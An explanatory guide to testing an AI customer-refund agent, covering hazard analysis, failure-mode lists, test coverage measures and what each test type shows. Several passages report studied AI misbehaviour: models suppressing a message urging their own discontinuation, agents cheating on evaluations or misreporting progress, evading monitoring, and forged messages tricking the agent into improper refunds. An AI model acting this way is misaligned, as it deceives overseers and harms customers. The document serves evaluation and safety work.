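STPA depends on an accurate control diagram. If the marketing team also sends vouchers to unhappy customers and the diagram leaves that team out, the checklist will not reveal that a customer could receive both a voucher and a refund. STPA also examines one action at a time, so it can easily miss a pattern across many conversations, such as refusing more valid claims from people who write in non-standard English. A list drawn from discrimination law helps catch such patterns, and the shop should add unequal treatment of customers as a tenth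 item. That item should be rated "high" because the same bias could affect thousands of people before anyone compared their cases.

### A general list for business systems

A company can also start from someone else's list. Badagi and colleagues sort fifteen failure modes of business AI systems into five categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Inventing facts; contradicting the documents supplied; retrieving the wrong documents |
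| Reasoning | Drawing a wrong conclusion from correct premises; abandoning instructions partway through; taking steps that each make sense but lead to a bad outcome |
| Safety | Obeying malicious instructions hidden in an input; fulfilling a request that breaks policy; satisfying a metric while defeating its purpose |
| Coordination | Forgetting earlier conversation; using the wrong tool or settings; letting sub-agents exceed their task; retrying forever |
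| Randomness and surprise | Passing on some runs and failing on others; showing unexpected abilities after a model update |

They argue that without such a classification, engineers test for whatever failures they happen to think of, and nobody can tell which risks remain. The categories also help testers choose tests. A tester can find grounding failures by comparing answers with the source documents, and safety failures by trying hostile inputs. Inconsistency shows up only in repeated runs. An agent can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so a tester who checks only the final answer will miss some of these failures.

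The fifteen modes work better as a prompt for ideas than as the shop's actual list. They overlap: if a forged message from a manager gets the agent to pay an improper claim, that is a malicious instruction, a breach of policy and arguably a misuse of the payment tool. A team that counted this one test as covering three modes would overstate its coverage. The list also has no separate entry for leaking personal information or treating customers unequally. It doesn't rate severity either, which only someone who knows how the agent will be used can do. For example, retrying forever is a nuisance if the agent is looking up an order but expensive if it is paying refunds.

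### Hazards that nobody has listed

Car makers face a similar problem with automated driving. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no part of the vehicle has broken. The draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), gives examples such as a system that fails to perceive its surroundings correctly or does something its driver did not expect. It also covers systems that use machine learning. The final version (ISO, 2022) has a clause on "the four scenario areas". Engineers assign each driving scenario to one of these areas according to whether they know about it and whether it makes the vehicle behave hazardously.

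The same division works for conversations with the refund agent:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A customer returns an unopened kettle, and the shop has tested this often. | A payment times out, and the agent may pay twice. |
| **Unknown** | A customer writes entirely in rhyme, which nobody tried, and the agent copes. | Nobody can give a current example. |

We can give examples for the last cell only in hindsight. The failure involving fake messages from head office belonged there until a red-teamer first tried one.

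Known and unknown hazards need different treatment. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that, under the standard, engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Engineers also search for unknown hazards. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency braking system, explains that a hazard found this way becomes a known one, and engineers can then work on it like any other.

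*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research, reports that the SOTIF standard provides no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. The standard instead lists 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) raises the more basic objection that the standard relies on engineers discovering hazards through repeated experiment, yet is based on the assumption that they can write a complete enough specification before the vehicle goes on the road.

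No one can show that a list of possible failures is complete, because checking it would require another list already known to be complete. Comparing two independently made lists can reveal gaps but can't rule them out. If the red team finds a failure that the STPA missed, the STPA was incomplete. If the two lists match exactly, both teams may still have overlooked the same failure, perhaps because they read the same policy document. A category as broad as "the agent does something harmful" covers every failure but gives a tester nothing specific to try. Narrower entries can be tested, but there could always be another one to add.

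The shop can at least record how each item got onto its list and keep adding items. It can also use the rate at which new failures turn up to estimate how many it hasn't found, though such estimates need their own assumptions.

### How much of these lists current tests reach

An incomplete list can still expose gaps in testing. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three safety benchmarks with the 45 categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. HarmBench covered 12 categories, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench covered only 32 even though it combines eight earlier benchmarks. For 21 categories, at most one of the three had any tests. None of the three benchmarks covered automated decision-making, unfair market practices or discrimination against people with protected characteristics. Two of those matter directly to a shop whose agent decides refunds.

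Zeng and colleagues had a reason to look for these gaps, because they were introducing a benchmark to fill them. Their benchmark has 5,694 prompts covering all 314 risks, but a test in the right category may still check for the wrong failure. One of their prompts on automated decisions describes a loan applicant's finances and asks the model to decide whether the applicant qualifies. A model gets full marks for refusing. The refund agent's job is to make automated decisions about money, so the shop needs to know whether those decisions are right and fair.

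Another group of researchers compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the EU Code's capabilities and propensities. They used a version with 13 capabilities and nine propensities, one fewer of each than the published Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance (a question could count towards both). No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Five questions concerned acting autonomously and 191 concerned using tools, the two abilities that most distinguish the refund agent from a chatbot.

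The well-covered categories are also tested less thoroughly than they appear to be. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. When they grouped capabilities and propensities under the Code's four named risks, 88.2% of all questions counted as relevant to harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these were about hallucination or bias, and only 642 dealt with manipulating, persuading or deceiving anyone. Loss of control had 844 questions. All but 31 were about a model's alignment with human intentions, and most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

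A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the questions, which is a reason to doubt the result. The researchers checked it on 597 questions labelled by human experts, and it found about three-quarters of the experts' capability labels. That figure is an average across capabilities, and the sample probably contained few questions about evading oversight, if any, so the check shows little about how well the model recognises them. If it recognised them at the average rate, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of its missing all of ten such questions would be about one in a million.

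The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. MMLU, an exam, and BBQ, a bias test, supplied 89% of the questions, and neither is designed to show whether a model can escape supervision. The researchers chose the six benchmarks because developers cite them most often in published reports. The results therefore show that these benchmarks cannot support a claim about loss of control, though other tests for it may exist.

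Developers and others do run more specialised tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records cyberattack and CBRN evaluations that developers have reported. Companies also commission confidential tests from outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The researchers reply that unpublished tests do not help anyone else check compliance. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but a confidential test can still lead a company to withhold a dangerous model.

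Specialised public tests have also begun to fill gaps that matter to businesses. *EU-Agent-Bench* gives an agent harmless requests that it could carry out lawfully or unlawfully, then checks its actions against the relevant EU law. *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios* (Willing, 2026) reports that leading models routinely failed key legal tests in a similar evaluation by Aithos, a research non-profit in Amsterdam. The report singles out customer-service agents as a concern.

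### Who does the testing

Outsiders do most of the evaluation of some failure modes, but only developers can examine others. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covers seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each topic, where 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result properly.

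Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. A developer's report scored 0 for every topic it left out, whereas outside studies were in the sample because they evaluated one of the topics. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, so a badly designed test can earn a 3 if its makers document it well.

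Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Bias reporting has been less steady, averaging 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they help a product sell, affect business measures or satisfy a regulator. The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, the company played it down.

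Outsiders can test a model's answers for bias, but they cannot tell from those answers how much energy its training used or how much its data labellers earned. Only about 8% of developers' reports mentioned labour conditions, and outsiders had hardly covered them either. Reuel and colleagues left out joint reports with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research because those dealt with dangers such as biological weapons. The low scores in their study therefore do not mean that developers neglect testing in general.

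The shop is an outsider to the model but the developer of the system around it. It depends on the provider for information about training, but only the shop can test its own refund rules, payment tool and handovers. No public benchmark will have its exact rules, and even τ-bench, the closest match, would miss the worst items on the shop's list. τ-bench checks the order database, so it could catch a duplicate refund or an unpaid claim if its tasks included them. But a message that reveals another customer's address doesn't change the database, and the refund for the burning kettle changes it in the way τ-bench would score as correct. The agent could pass with both critical failures, so the shop has to write those tests itself.

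## Measuring how much a set of tests covers

A coverage figure is a fraction, and it means little to a reader who doesn't know what the testers chose as the denominator. If the shop writes one test for each of the ten failure modes on its list, it can report 100% coverage. But if every test features a polite customer with a cracked kettle, the tests cover only a small part of the conversations its agent will handle.

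Work on AI uses four main kinds of denominator:

- risks, as when researchers compared benchmarks with the AIR 2024 categories and the EU Code
- inputs and conditions, such as the kinds of customer, order and request that a system will meet
- combinations of conditions, such as an angry customer whose payment also times out
- internal states of a network, such as which of its units respond strongly to at least one test

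*Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that any coverage measure needs three properties. Adding a test should never lower the score, the order of the tests should not affect it, and it should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell how far they are from full coverage.

The share of listed failure modes that the shop has tested meets all three conditions, but it can still fall when the list grows. If the shop has tested all ten listed failure modes and a red-teamer finds an eleventh, coverage drops from 100% to 91%, although the shop now knows more. A team that has to hit a coverage target therefore has a reason not to look for new failures. The figure also doesn't measure how thoroughly the shop has tested each failure mode, because one test counts as coverage just as 2,000 do.

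### Grids of capabilities and scenarios

In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for testing the language software of the time, such as programs that classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The tester draws a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, such as "The food was not good", which is unfavourable. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city, and checks that the result stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "I hated the service" to a review should not make the result more favourable.

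The grid's main use is to show which cells are empty. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Some of that gain came from writing more tests, but the number of bugs found per test was also nearly 50% higher. The shop could use the same columns with its own rows. An invariance test for refund decisions might change only the customer's name, which would also help check for the unequal treatment that the shop added to its list.

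HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, tested whole models on a grid of 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news, and seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team could measure 98 of the 112 combinations, or 87.5%. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same ones. The team raised the average to 96.0% for 30 models.

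The rise in coverage made it possible to compare models fairly, which was HELM's purpose. But coverage was a percentage of the scenarios the team had chosen, and in 2022 those did not include agents that operate payment tools, so a model could have reached 100% coverage without anyone learning whether it would refund an order twice.

Later grids have often replaced linguistic skills with risks. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk that people lose control of an AI system into three factors: misaligned motives, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. It splits these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation and deception, and tests them with 29 tasks. To check whether the results predict failures, it compares a combined score with how often models failed in 400 simulated cases.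 The correlation was 0.84 across 13 models and 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios.

Few people who make such grids attempt a check like this. However, Huang and colleagues built each simulated scenario by combining aspects from the same list of 13, so a risk missing from the list would also be missing from the scenarios. The correlation supports the scores as a measure of the listed risks, but it doesn't show whether the list covers enough.

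### Combinations of conditions

A grid has two dimensions, and a conversation with the refund agent varies in more ways than that. Suppose the shop picks six factors:

| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the claim | Damaged, missing, wrong item, unwanted | 4 |
| Amount claimed | Up to £50, over £50 and up to £200, above £200 | 3 |
| Earlier refunds on the order | None, partial, full, pending, disputed with the bank | 5 |
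| Identity check | Customer passes, fails, refuses | 3 |
| Payment tool | Works, returns an error, times out | 3 |
| Customer's message | Clear, vague, angry, in non-standard English, self-contradictory, claims a manager's approval | 6 |

There are 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 3,240 combinations. Running each one ten times, to allow for the agent's inconsistency, would take 32,400 conversations.

Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every small group of values instead of every full combination. In two-way, or pairwise, coverage, each value of each factor must appear with each value of every other factor in at least one test. Multiplying the numbers of values for each pair of factors, then adding the results for all 15 pairs, gives 236 pairs of values. One such pair is a payment that times out and an order with a partial refund.

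A single test sets a value for all six factors, so it covers 15 of the 236 pairs. The shop needs at least 30 tests to cover every pair, because six kinds of message and five refund histories make 30 pairs, and each test can include only one of those. This is more than the 16 tests you would get by dividing 236 by 15. A well-chosen set of 30 tests does cover all 236 pairs. Thirty tests picked at random would cover about 83% of them on average.

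For three-way coverage, the three largest factors set the minimum at 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 tests. The general term is t-way coverage, where t is the number of factors in each group. The same 30 pairwise tests get very different figures depending on t:

| What the shop counts | Total | Share the 30 tests cover |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 24 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 236 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 1,218 | At most 49% |
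| Full combinations | 3,240 | 0.9% |

Suppose the agent wrongly pays only when the customer claims a manager's approval, the order already has a partial refund and the amount is under £50. Those three factors have 90 combinations, and 30 tests can cover at most a third of them. The shop could have full pairwise coverage and still be more likely than not to miss this failure.

A test can also contain a pair without exercising it. If the customer fails the identity check, the agent should refuse to pay, so it never calls the payment tool and the planned timeout never happens. The test counts as covering a timeout on a partly refunded order, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle one. The shop has to check the records to see which conditions occurred, and write extra tests for the pairs that other conditions blocked.

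The case for testing small groups comes largely from Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a 2004 study, they used failure reports to work out how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. One or two conditions were enough to trigger about 97% of the failures in recalled medical devices and about 76% of those in a web browser. None of the failures they analysed needed more than six. The study covered only failures that people had noticed and diagnosed, so it probably missed some of the more complex ones.

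A plausible reason for this pattern in ordinary software is that programmers write code as a series of decisions, each of which usually depends on only a few conditions. The finding should therefore also apply to the parts of the refund agent that are ordinary code, including the payment tool, the £200 cap and the message filter.

It is much less clear that the NIST finding carries over to the language model. A model's reply depends on the whole conversation, and no rule limits how many details can matter together. The values being tested are also less precise than settings in a program. "Angry" covers thousands of possible messages, so an agent that handles one angry customer may fail with the next. Pairwise testing is still a sensible way to spread 30 tests across different situations, but the shop cannot use the NIST percentages to claim that it has found most of the model's failures.

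### An experiment with twelve factors

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), varied many conditions at once to find out what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, meaning actions that break norms or go against people's intentions. The researchers built 11 environments where a model could take such actions. In one, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert about an AI. In another, an assistant that selected messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

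The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they affected what a model pursuing a goal might gain or lose by misbehaving. These included a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and human review of its actions. The six non-strategic factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions about acting independently.

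The factors had two to eight values each, giving 7,372,800 combinations. The researchers chose values at random for each run and collected 628,653 runs across 23 models. That averages about 2,500 runs for each model in each environment, or roughly 0.03% of the combinations. Even the rarest pairs of values, expected once in 64 runs, would still appear about 39 times in a sample of that size. The actual counts varied because the researchers sampled some models and environments more heavily, and seven of the 11 environments lacked at least one factor.

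They then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each factor:

odds of an unsanctioned action = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the starting level for each model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Because the terms are added inside the exponential, each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. The analysis was Bayesian, so it gave a range of plausible values for each effect as well as a best estimate.

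The researchers measured how much the fit to the data improved with the strategic factors alone (A), the non-strategic factors alone (B), and all 12 factors together (C). They defined the strategic share as (A − B + C) / (2C), which equals A/C if the two groups' contributions simply add up. The strategic share was slightly over half overall, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data.

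The most influential factors were giving the AI a goal, creating a conflict over goals, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it to act independently or consult someone. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, the two goal factors each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour about 1.5-fold. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, though this varied a good deal between models. The importance of the strategic factors as a group did not change with capability.

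When a goal or a goal conflict had a large effect in a particular model and environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. The effects of human review were weaker and less consistent. If a condition makes misbehaviour more likely in one setting and less likely in another, a tester who tries it in only one setting can draw the wrong conclusion.

The regression can't show whether the NIST finding applies to language models, because it has no terms for combinations of factors. Suppose the refund agent pays 1% of ordinary improper claims, falsely saying that a manager approved the refund triples the odds of payment, and anger doubles them. For an angry customer who also lies about approval, the regression predicts six times the odds, or a rate of about 5.7%. If the shop saw 40% instead, the two conditions would be interacting. The shop could add a term for that pair, but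 it would need enough runs with both conditions to estimate it.

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they changed the environments until some appeared. This can produce misleading results. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the misbehaviour will probably decrease even if the threat had no special importance. To reduce this problem, the team tried out its changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. That helps with comparing factors, but the rates still come from environments designed to produce bad behaviour. Some models' outputs also mentioned that the scenario was a test.

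Some of the behaviour also had innocent explanations. In one environment, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When goals conflicted, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, and the researchers counted this as unsanctioned. AISI's summary treats the overall results as evidence that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says it provides no direct evidence on the deeper questions about models' motives.

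The results for GPT-5 show how much can depend on a single test environment. It took no unsanctioned actions in 5,309 runs across ten environments. In the eleventh, where it had to compile a review of security alerts, it failed to flag an incorrect automated decision in 678 of 2,248 runs, or 30%. Confusion about the task may explain some of these failures. Even so, a tester who used only the other ten environments would have reported no failures.

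### Coverage inside the network

Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing conditions by measuring what the tests do inside the network. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a number. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It was meant to adapt code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code coverage is of little use for a network because a network runs much the same code for every image.

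Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 and one neuron (17%) at 0.75.

Coverage also depends on the type of network. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, together covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that some networks use a function whose output is always above zero. With a threshold of zero, a single image would cover nearly all their neurons. Another common function gives outputs from −1 to 1, so the same image would cover far fewer. Two equally accurate networks could therefore get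 very different figures from the same tests.

Coverage gaps are also hard to act on. A programmer can read a line of code that no test has run and work out how to reach it, but an inactive neuron has no obvious meaning. Byun (2022) notes in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that retraining can also change a network completely and invalidate earlier coverage measurements.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to fool a network, and added a term that favored activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images and tried them on eight networks that classified images or steered cars.

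Only two of 64 results on finding defects showed a strong positive correlation with neuron coverage, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with negative correlations in 44 of 64 results. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to maximise neuron coverage, though they do not conclude that it is useless.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier studies supporting structural coverage had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little. Kim and colleagues add that adversarial examples are only one kind of fault. A test set of only adversarial examples might find many failures but leave most ordinary inputs untested.

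More elaborate measures have their own problems. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so adding tests can reduce measured coverage. The measure's inventors therefore counted only tests that raise the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled one test set 20 times, the lowest score was 10.42% below the highest.

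These experiments used image and driving networks, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. Whether the findings apply to language models makes no practical difference to the shop, because it rents its model and cannot see the neurons.

### Dividing up inputs by meaning

A tester without access to the network being tested can still measure how widely the test inputs vary in meaning. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl use manifold combination coverage to do this for images. They train a separate network to compress each image into a few numbers that capture its main features and from which it can be approximately reconstructed. They then divide the range of each number into sections to form a grid of cells, and calculate the share of cells that the tests reach.

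The demonstration divided the range of each of two numbers into ten sections, which made 100 cells. It used 45 images of handwritten digits, deliberately leaving out every 2 and 6, and these images reached 34 cells. Turning some of the empty cells back into images produced the missing digits. This is an advantage over neuron coverage because the tester can see what to add.

The grid grows quickly, however. The main experiments used seven numbers with five or six sections each, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. Even if each reached a different cell, 10,000 tests could cover at most 13% of the smaller grid or 4% of the larger. A low percentage on such a grid is not a concern, and is useful mainly for comparing test sets.

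Byun and colleagues compared their measure, manifold coverage, with several based on neurons, using nine networks and test sets of equal size. Tests chosen using manifold coverage found about as many failures as those chosen using the neuron-based measures, and were a more representative mix of inputs. But most of the neuron-based measures were not consistently better than choosing tests at random. Prioritizing the inputs the network was least certain about often helped more than any coverage measure, but it needs a large pool of possible tests and doesn't show what the pool lacks.

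The consultancy BCG promotes a similar idea, semantic coverage, for language systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Software splits the documents into short passages, maps them by meaning, and groups similar ones. It then places the test questions on the same map and reports how many groups have questions nearby. In BCG's example, a bank's assistant does well in early tests, but the map then shows almost no test questions about retirement accounts, which make up 12% of the documents and generate many of the calls.

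The shop could make such a map from its refund policy, but a map of past conversations would be more useful, because customers ask about things the policy doesn't cover. Similar meaning is also a poor guide to risk. "Can I have a refund for this kettle?" and "Can I have another refund for this kettle?" would be close together on the map, but only the second tests for a duplicate refund. BCG describes the scores as directional and says they do not replace human judgement.

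### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Software engineers have measured code coverage for decades, and they still argue about how well it predicts a test suite's ability to find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines each. They made 31,000 test suites by randomly selecting from the developers' own tests. They measured fault-finding with mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a reversed condition. A good suite should fail when it runs on a mutant.

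Suites with higher coverage generally caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was usually low to moderate. Controlling for size lowered it from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a date-handling program, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage, including one similar to a requirement for the most critical aircraft software, predicted fault-finding no better than counting the statements that ran.

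Holmes later co-wrote a paper disputing this way of allowing for size. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) shows that it can hide a real relationship. In one example, a random suite containing a tenth of the available tests had a 91% chance of finding the fault. Because almost every suite of that size found it, the results varied too little for any measure to have a correlation above 0.56 with fault detection.

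Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing tests, using 231 real faults. Adding tests that reached new code found more faults than adding the same number at random. Once the tests had covered all the code they could, this method could no longer guide the choice of tests. Adding tests that caught new mutants then found still more faults.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage helps a tester choose what to add next, but it is a poor measure of how good the finished tests are. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise recommend using coverage to find poorly tested parts of a program and advise against making it a target.

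One reason is that tests can exercise something without checking it properly. In HSQLDB, a database program, suites with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran. The shop could make the same mistake if its test of the kettle fire checked only whether the agent refunded £30. That test would count towards coverage of dangerous products, but it would pass even if nobody alerted the staff.

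If the shop reaches 100% on its list of failure modes and on its 236 pairs, it can say that it has tried everything it planned to try. It still has to report separately how often the agent passed, since an agent that failed half the tests would have the same coverage. It also needs evidence that the tests would detect a failure, which mutants can provide with little effort. The shop could delete the identity-check rule from a copy of the agent's instructions and confirm by hand that the altered agent pays people who haven't proved who they are. If the altered agent still passes the identity tests, those tests need rewriting.

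## What each type of test can and cannot show

Testing every item on a list of failure modes does not settle what a pass on each one means, because that depends on the type of test. The refund agent might answer a written question about duplicate refunds correctly and still pay twice when the payment tool times out. The shop could draw on nine types:

| Type of test | What the shop would do | What a good result would support |
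|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | Ask 300 questions about the refund policy and have a program grade the answers | The model can state the policy |
| Component test | Send payments of £199, £200 and £201 to the payment tool | The cap works on single payments |
| Simulated agent task | Run the agent on a copy of the order database with simulated customers | The agent can resolve these cases from start to finish |
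| Red teaming | Pay skilled people to try to get refunds they aren't owed | People with that skill, time and access did not succeed |
| Propensity test | Present doubtful claims and see which way the agent leans | In these situations it is neither too generous nor too suspicious |
| Uplift study | Give half of the staff the agent's summaries of disputed claims | Staff decide such claims better with the summaries |
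| Field trial | Have the agent propose refunds to real customers while staff approve each one | Its proposals suit the claims that customers really make |
| Staged release | Give the agent 1% of conversations, then more if monitoring finds no problem | Detected failures stayed within the limit at that scale |
| Inspection of internals | Ask the provider to look inside the model for signs of known problems | The provider found none of the signs it knew how to look for |

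### Finding a failure and finding none

If a tester gets the agent to refund the same kettle twice, the tester should first rule out a mistake in the test, such as a copied order record that left out the first refund. If the test was sound, the shop can no longer claim that this version never refunds an item twice, but a single example doesn't show how often it happens.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. Suppose an employee spends a lunch break sending the agent 20 improper claims, while a team of fraud specialists spends two weeks doing the same with the agent's instructions in front of them. If neither gets any money, both will report zero successful attacks, but the specialists were far more likely to find any weakness. "No failures found" therefore means little without a record of who searched, for how long and with what access. It also helps to know whether the same people could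 find a weakness that someone had planted for them. Testers can use statistics to put an upper limit on the failure rate from clean runs on randomly chosen conversations, but not from a search of unknown strength.

It is easier to show that an AI system has an ability than to show that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that when a system completes a task, such as identifying a class of security flaws, it has conclusively demonstrated that ability. The abilities evaluators observe are therefore a lower bound on what the system can do. If it fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to bring it out.

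A lower bound on an agent's abilities is useful to someone worried about a dangerous ability, but it gives little assurance to a shop that wants good service. Customers need the agent to handle claims correctly nearly every time, and one correctly handled claim shows only that it can handle such a claim.

### Questions, components and simulated tasks

Question sets are the cheapest way to test a model's knowledge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AISI in October 2024, describes using a language model to grade open-ended answers against marking guides written by experts. AISI calibrates the grader using scores from human experts. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone, since they do not mirror real use. The International Network for Advanced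 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that automation can lead evaluators to test whatever a machine can score easily.

These scores are more useful for comparing models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such a comparison a relative capability assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe enough to release, the developer can infer that the new model probably poses no greater biological risk. The inference fails if the new model scored low because it refused to answer questions, or if it has gained an ability that the benchmarks don't measure, such as operating a computer.

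Component tests check one part of a system at a time. They are easy to run after every change, and when one fails, the shop knows which part to check. But they miss failures that happen even when each part works correctly, such as the £450 claim split into three.

Combining results from component tests also requires care. Suppose the model reveals another customer's details in one conversation in 1,000, and the message filter catches 95% of such messages in its own test. Multiplying the model's leak rate by the 5% that the filter misses gives one leak in 20,000 conversations. This estimate is right only if the filter also catches 95% of the model's real leaks. If the filter was tested on full postal addresses, but the model usually leaks by mentioning what a neighbour ordered, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

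Simulated agent tasks test the parts together. Evaluators usually run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that an agent that can run code and interact with important systems could otherwise do real damage during a test. Many cybersecurity tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, where the agent has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer. A program can score the result by checking whether the agent found it.

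A pass rate doesn't show how the agent completed its tasks. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that two models with similar pass rates may differ in safety, because one may be more prone to disruptive actions or to misreporting its progress. Agents also pass some tasks by cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A tester who counts those passes as genuine overrates the agent's skill and overlooks its willingness to cheat.

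Reading the full record, or transcript, of each run would reveal more, but transcripts have become enormous. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed an evaluation in which agents doing AI research generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. This is roughly the length of 100 novels, at around three-quarters of a word per token. Their software uses language models to label phases of the work and links each label to the supporting part of the transcript so that a person can check it. The labels showed agents busy with operations and writing up, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses, which a score for the finished manuscript could have missed.

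Simulations also introduce their own errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can shift coding scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models.

### How effort and computing budget limit a result

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's 2024 account lists rewriting prompts, changing settings such as temperature, training the model further, bypassing its safeguards, and adding tools. Elicitation can inflate scores if evaluators refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI uses separate tasks for each.

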